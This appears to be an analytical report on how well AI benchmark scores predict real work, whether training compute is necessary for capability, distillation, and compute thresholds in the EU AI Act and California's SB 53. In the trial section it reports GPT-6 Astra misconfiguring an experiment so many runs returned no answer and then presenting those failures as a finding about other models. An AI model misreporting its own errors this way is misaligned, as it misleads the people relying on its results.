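Most benchmarks also test each task separately, so they can't show whether a model improves with practice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described a test in which models played the same complex board game repeatedly and showed little evidence of learning from experience. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a way to track such gaps. It lists more than sixty AI research tasks and rates how far AI can automate each, so readers can see which parts of the job a rising score covers.

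### Scores compared with real work

In an October 2026 trial, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own staff's work in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

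Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but that a manager would have rejected all of their work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, Astra set a limit on answer length that was too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

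In November, Epoch AI ran another trial with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two led the ECI, but Hong reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee. Even the models with the top scores on the best available index could not do this work unaided.

An average of 65% could overstate or understate how close models are to doing the work. It could overstate it because the requirements they miss may be the hardest ones, as Hong and colleagues point out. It could understate it because a 30-point rise in the average could turn a model that almost never finishes a task properly into one that usually does. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65%, it meets all ten about 1% of the time, and at 95%, it does so about 60% of the time.

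The trial's design also tends to understate progress. Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers drop each task once models can do it, the average will stay low however many tasks models take over. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, which describes an earlier attempt by one researcher, recommends regularly retesting models on the same real tasks. That would avoid the problem if completed tasks still counted toward the average.

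Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, and other employers may have lower standards or more routine work. The trial also didn't let models revise their work after feedback, as a new employee could.

### Weak models or slow adoption?

AI may score well on tests but change little in the economy either because it cannot do the whole job or because companies have not yet reorganised their work to benefit from it. Epoch AI's trial mostly isolates the first explanation, because the models were given the files and accounts they needed. They still fell short.

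Studies of whole industries mix weaknesses of the model with delays in the human work around it. In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match. The extra code might have been worth little, which would be a weakness of the model. But a release also requires people to decide what to build, review the code, test it and support customers, and those steps may not have sped up.

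Slow steps outside coding could explain the whole difference. Growth of 180% means 2.8 times as much coding. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work on a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The work per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8, or 77% of what it was, so the same staff can produce 30% more releases. The study shows that a forecaster can't infer the amount of useful software from a coding score alone, but it doesn't show that coding benchmarks exaggerate how well models write code.

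If slow adoption is the obstacle, economic effects could keep growing for years without better models, but companies can't reorganise their way around models that are too weak. Software companies probably face both problems, because a model that occasionally makes serious mistakes also creates more reviewing work.

### When scores are too low

Benchmarks can also understate frontier capability when scores near the maximum. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed four models or model groups with 97–100% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the same test earlier that year. The test can no longer show which of the four is best or how much better the next model is. GPQA Diamond has a similar problem, with all six models in OpenAI's comparison scoring between 92.6% and 96.0%.

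In mathematics, models have kept improving beyond what a benchmark of problems with known answers can measure. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and it also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best result of 240. Astra likewise found and used two previously unknown flaws during OpenAI's test on recent vulnerabilities.

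A combined index is less affected by saturation than a single test, as long as analysts keep adding harder benchmarks. Only three benchmarks in Zhu's data were saturated if saturation means that frontier models score within 5 points of the maximum, and six were if it means within 10 points.

Testers may also fail to draw out what a model can do. OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 is one example. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) gives an older one, describing that model as very sensitive to the software around it, or harness. A low score from a single harness shows only that the model failed in that harness, so testers have to try several to find the limit of a model's ability.

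Public scores leave out models that companies have not released. If a company's best model is three months ahead of its public one, and the ECI rises 14 points a year, the company's public score is about 3.5 points below its best model's.

### Errors in level and errors in slope

As with METR's human task times, an error that is the same for every model leaves the slope of a trend line unchanged. The slope is wrong only if the error changes over time:

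measured growth = true growth + yearly change in the error

Suppose an index rises 14 points a year from 2024 to 2026. If contamination adds nothing to the 2024 models' scores and 4 points to the 2026 models' scores, true growth is 12 points a year.

| Source of error | Effect on level | Effect on slope |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination and training for the test | Too high | Too steep if the effect grows with each generation of models |
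| Publishing the best of several results | Too high | Small, unless the number of attempts grows enormously |
| Faulty questions | Too low | Too flat near the top of the scale |
| Differences between harnesses | Either direction | Too steep if testers use better harnesses for newer models |
| Mostly automatically marked tasks | Depends on the scale | Too steep if those tasks improve faster than others |
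| Saturation | Too low | Too flat |
| Unreleased models | Too low | None if the delay before release stays the same |

Comparing two models cancels any error that affects both equally, so ExploitBench could rank Sol and Astra correctly even though both scores were misleadingly high. In the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the two models used different harnesses, so errors may not have cancelled.

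Contamination and automatic marking probably make capability indices too steep, while saturation and faulty questions make them too flat. These errors can offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to balance exactly, and nobody has measured all of them for the same index. Testers could narrow the uncertainty by giving old and new models the same fresh questions, as OpenAI did for two models, and repeating this across many subjects and several years.

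## Is compute necessary but not sufficient for capability?

Compute is not sufficient for capability, because models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in capability. Whether it is necessary depends on what it is needed for. The claim could mean that a given capability, such as passing a certain exam, always takes at least a certain amount of compute. It could mean that nobody can lead the field at a given date with much less compute than their rivals. Or it could mean that nobody can improve on today's best models without using more compute.

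Sevilla's publications on compute trends mostly make a weaker claim. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues named compute, data and algorithmic advances as the three fundamental factors in progress, and treated compute as a "quantifiable proxy". In a 2024 update for Epoch AI, Sevilla and Roldán called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have". That year Sevilla also told Filan that scale was "not the whole picture", because methods were improving too. A good predictor of an outcome need not be necessary or sufficient for it, as with height and success at basketball.

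Sevilla came closest to the stronger claim as a co-author of *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission. He and his co-authors write that enough pre-training compute seems to provide "a necessary foundation" for capabilities that post-training then brings out. They don't say how much is enough, and they note that they may not all agree with every claim in the study.

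The claim is also hard to test if the meaning of "compute" keeps changing. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that the industry has talked about scaling since GPT-3, but what it scales has shifted from parameters to compute, data, reinforcement learning and the length of a model's reasoning. Someone who switches to a new quantity whenever the old one stops growing can't be proved wrong, so a fair test has to stick to one quantity, such as training compute.

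### The same compute, very different models

Compute is not literally sufficient for capability, since a developer could use 10^27 FLOP to train a model on random characters. A more reasonable claim is that among competent developers, the one who uses more compute gets the better model. Four models whose developers published parameter and training token counts provide a test of this claim. Their compute figures come from those counts and not from benchmark scores, so comparing them with Epoch AI's capability scores isn't circular.

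| Model | Released | Training compute | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 111.7 | 103.6–118.6 |
| Llama 3-8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 116.3 | 108.7–119.3 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |

Meta used 11.5 times as much compute for Llama 3.1-405B as DeepSeek used for V3, but V3 scored 4.1 points higher. The intervals overlap between 128.6 and 130.8, so V3's lead isn't certain. If the errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, there is about a 93% chance that V3 is the more capable model.

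Within a model family, each tenfold increase in training compute has added about 9 ECI points, so Llama 3.1-405B, which used 11.5 times as much compute as V3, should have scored about 9.5 points higher. Even a tie would therefore be evidence that compute is not sufficient for capability. V3's lead of 4.1 points is equivalent to 2.9 times as much compute, which means DeepSeek got as much from each FLOP as Meta would have got from about 33 (2.9 × 11.5). Other plausible values for the 9-point figure give 25 to 80. General progress in methods over the five months between the releases would explain a factor of only about 2.

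Falcon-180B and DeepSeek-V3 are an even clearer case. Falcon used slightly more compute, but V3 scored 21 points higher, and their intervals are far apart. V3 came out almost 16 months later, so its developers had better methods and data.

The comparison of Falcon-180B with Llama 3-8B is better known but less convincing. Hooker (2024) writes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the smaller model, Llama, easily outperforms Falcon. Llama leads by 4.6 points on the ECI, but the intervals are so wide that there is about a one-in-five chance that Falcon is better.

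Hooker also compares parameters, which are a poor guide to compute. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3-8B, but it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens rather than about 15 trillion, so it used only about five times as much compute. Llama 3-8B used more than twice as much training compute as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Hooker's chart of small models overtaking large ones on the Open LLM Leaderboard has the same problem, because some of the small models may have used more compute than the large ones they beat.

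### No fixed amount for a fixed capability

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. Ho and colleagues found a steady decline for text prediction, and the same is true of broader ability. GPT-4 was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 126.2 on the ECI. DeepSeek-V3, released less than two years later, scores 7 points higher with a sixth of that compute. Microsoft's Phi-4, released the same month as V3, scores 131.0 with about a twenty-fifth of GPT-4's compute, based on its 14 billion parameters and roughly 10 trillion training tokens.

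Capability must require some minimum amount of compute at any given time, and that minimum seems to be much lower for a narrow skill than for general ability. Erben and colleagues report that developers once needed models of about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Fine-tuning on good synthetic data later raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute, and brought a 125-million-parameter model to 63%. But these small models seem to lack the flexibility to reason across many subjects.

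### Has anyone led with far less compute?

OpenAI's o1 probably outperformed a model trained with far more compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) speculatively estimates that o1 used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that post-training used little compute. xAI used more than ten times as much for Grok 3, which scored 139.1 on the ECI against o1's 142.7. Smaller models from large companies have also set records. o1-mini had the highest score of any model when it came out in September 2024, though only by a point, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash led among models without long reasoning that December.

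A model can lead without using the most training compute, but no developer with little compute has produced a leading model. All 23 models that Epoch AI lists as record-setters since GPT-4 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, which have some of the largest compute budgets in the industry. These companies use most of their R&D compute for experiments and other work outside the final training run, and a small model may depend on that work. For instance, OpenAI's mini models were probably trained using larger ones.

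The claim that compute is necessary at the frontier is therefore better supported for developers than for individual models. Even for developers, the evidence is a correlation among very few companies. The companies with the most compute also pay the highest salaries, and they may lead partly because of the researchers they attract.

### Would progress stop without more compute?

According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the previous model, and people could easily notice the improvement. This doesn't show how much developers would have achieved with constant compute.

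Capability would probably keep rising for a while if training compute stopped growing. Methods that cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of 3 to 6 a year would add about 4 to 7 ECI points a year at the rate used above, close to the pace of improvement before reasoning models. The gain could be lower, because developers found those methods while their compute for experiments was growing, and some of the best methods help more in larger runs.

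The comparison of Grok 3 with GPT-6 Astra showed that recent progress hasn't required much growth in the largest known training runs. But the industry's total compute grew much faster than those runs did between the two releases, so nobody has yet seen what happens when compute of every kind stops growing.

### Borrowing another developer's compute

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else has spent. In the strict sense, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. If q is the teacher's probability for a token and p is the student's, training reduces this sum over all tokens:

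loss = −Σ q × ln p

In ordinary pre-training, q is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. A teacher provides more information. After "The largest city in Australia is", it might give "Sydney" 80% and "Melbourne" 15%, so the student learns that Melbourne is a near miss, which a single sentence of text wouldn't show. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind.

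"Distillation" also means training a model on text that a teacher model generates, which a developer can collect as an ordinary customer. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens.

Much less can be enough. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models using about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results:

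| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

By the 6ND rule, one pass through those examples would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student, roughly a five-thousandth of R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP. But Alibaba had already pre-trained that student on about 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. With pre-training included, the student used nearly as much compute as R1. Distillation saved compute only on teaching the student to reason.

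The smallest student did use far less compute than R1. It kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of its science knowledge, as measured by GPQA, where guessing alone earns 25%. The compute savings from distillation therefore look much larger on some tests than on others. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training recipe, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on distillation's contribution.

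With distillation, a developer can train a student model to reach a capability with far less compute than anyone has needed before, but somebody still had to use the compute to train the teacher. Whether distillation is an exception to the claim that compute is necessary for capability therefore depends on whether the teacher's training is counted.

### What developers with less compute have achieved

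Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A method that helps every company equally leaves this gap unchanged, so MiniMax and Z.ai can catch up only through methods that help them more than they help richer rivals.

Copying ideas helps small developers somewhat. In 2021 a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, before DeepMind had published the details. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the team used half as much compute as DeepMind. The team's system scored 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. But large companies can also copy small ones, especially those that publish their models. Large companies can run more experiments, and they developed many of the most important methods, including reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap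 but probably doesn't close it.

The ECI scores from mid-2026 fit that conclusion. The table lists recent models from four Chinese developers and the month when the best model in the world first exceeded each score.

| Developer and model | Released | ECI | Record passed this score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | March 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro 0813 | August 2026 | 155.2 | February 2026 | 6 months |
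| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | November 2025 | 7 months |
| MiniMax, M3 | June 2026 | 147.8 | August 2025 | 10 months |

Each score is uncertain by at least two or three points, equivalent to at least two months of progress at the current pace. Kimi K3 scored almost 10 points more than the best model of a year earlier, and the DeepSeek and Z.ai models scored about 5 points more, but MiniMax's M3 was less than a point ahead. None of the four led the field, and in July the best model was still 5 points ahead of Kimi K3. If developers tune distilled models to popular benchmarks, as Epoch AI suspects, the real lag may be longer.

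Leading companies could also make distillation harder by keeping their best models private or selling them only to chosen customers. A student model trained only on its teacher's answers is unlikely to surpass the teacher, so a developer that wants to lead still needs its own reinforcement learning.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to single out models for extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework,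 fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds as a first filter, while accepting that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each link is imperfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.5.

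Their case rests on practical advantages:

- A developer can estimate compute before training starts, while a capability test needs a trained model.
- Cloud companies can check compute without seeing the model.
- With a given set of methods, a developer can't reduce compute without making the model worse.
- A threshold mostly spares small developers, since 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in rented chips by their estimate.

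On this view, crossing the threshold should trigger evaluations, and the evaluations should determine which safeguards a model needs. The EU already treats online platforms in a similar way, placing extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly EU users.

Hooker objects that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP as its threshold, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Vague rules for counting FLOP are also easy for developers to game. Hooker would replace the fixed number with a percentile of each year's models and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay misrepresents existing regulations and overlooks the threshold's role as a filter. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hooker returned to the argument in a later paper, *On the slow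 death of scaling*.

Both sides agree that compute is a poor measure of risk. They disagree about how often a compute filter fails and how serious its failures are. False alarms are tolerable because an evaluation can clear a harmless model, but missing a dangerous model is worse because nobody has to evaluate a model that the filter doesn't flag.

### Models that the thresholds miss

The table applies both thresholds to six models, regardless of whether the laws were in force when the models came out.

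| Model | Training compute | ECI | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 126.2 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 129.0 | Yes | No |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 139.1 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 139.7 | No | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3 × 10^24 FLOP plus post-training | 146.1 | Probably not | Probably not |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 146.9 | Yes | Yes |

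When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the model was within 3 points of the best in the world, and its training had used less than half the 10^25 FLOP that triggers the EU's presumption. Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched Grok 4 four months after the latter's release. Moonshot hasn't said how much compute Kimi's post-training took, but the total would pass 10^25 FLOP only if post-training took more than twice as much as pre-training. These models, which the threshold misses, support Hooker's argument better than the Falcon example does. The Commission can partly remedy the problem by designating models below the threshold.

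Counting post-training compute doesn't solve the problem. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, since fine-tuning usually added about 1%. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting everything that directly updates the final model unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. But R1's total is still below both thresholds, even with reinforcement learning included. Reasoning training can add much more capability per FLOP than pre-training, so a simple sum understates what a reasoning model can do. Users can also raise a model's performance with more inference compute, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that a threshold covering this would have to depend on how people use the model.

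Distillation is even harder to count. Erben and colleagues would include a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They would exclude the compute used to generate text that developers could reuse to train other models. The AI Act's recital, by contrast, includes synthetic data generation in the total. By the study's two tests, the compute that trained the teacher wouldn't count either. A student trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would stay below the EU's threshold even if its teacher had used 100 times as much. If one company makes both models, the teacher at least faces its own scrutiny, but if a competitor makes the student, it's possible that nobody has to evaluate what the student learned.

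### Should the thresholds rise or fall?

A fixed compute threshold won't serve its purpose for long. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that progress in hardware and software will gradually weaken many rules based on compute. Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on what it is meant to cover. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a threshold for a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would have to fall to about 10^24 by 2026. A threshold meant to cover only frontier models would have to rise with the largest training runs.

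Erben and colleagues prefer a threshold that rises with the frontier. They recommend raising the EU's training-compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggest setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. GPT-6 Astra reportedly used nearly 10^27 FLOP, so that rule would also give about 10^26 today.

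Without such changes, the number of covered models could grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. Raising the threshold would keep regulators' workload manageable, but they would miss even more models like R1.

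Regulators could also apply some rules to companies instead of models, as Epoch AI and its co-authors suggest and as California's revenue test partly does. This approach fits the evidence that the leading developers are those with the most compute, whichever of their models is best. Such rules could also cover a small distilled model from a large company. A small developer with a capable distilled model would still escape, unless regulators also tested models below the thresholds.
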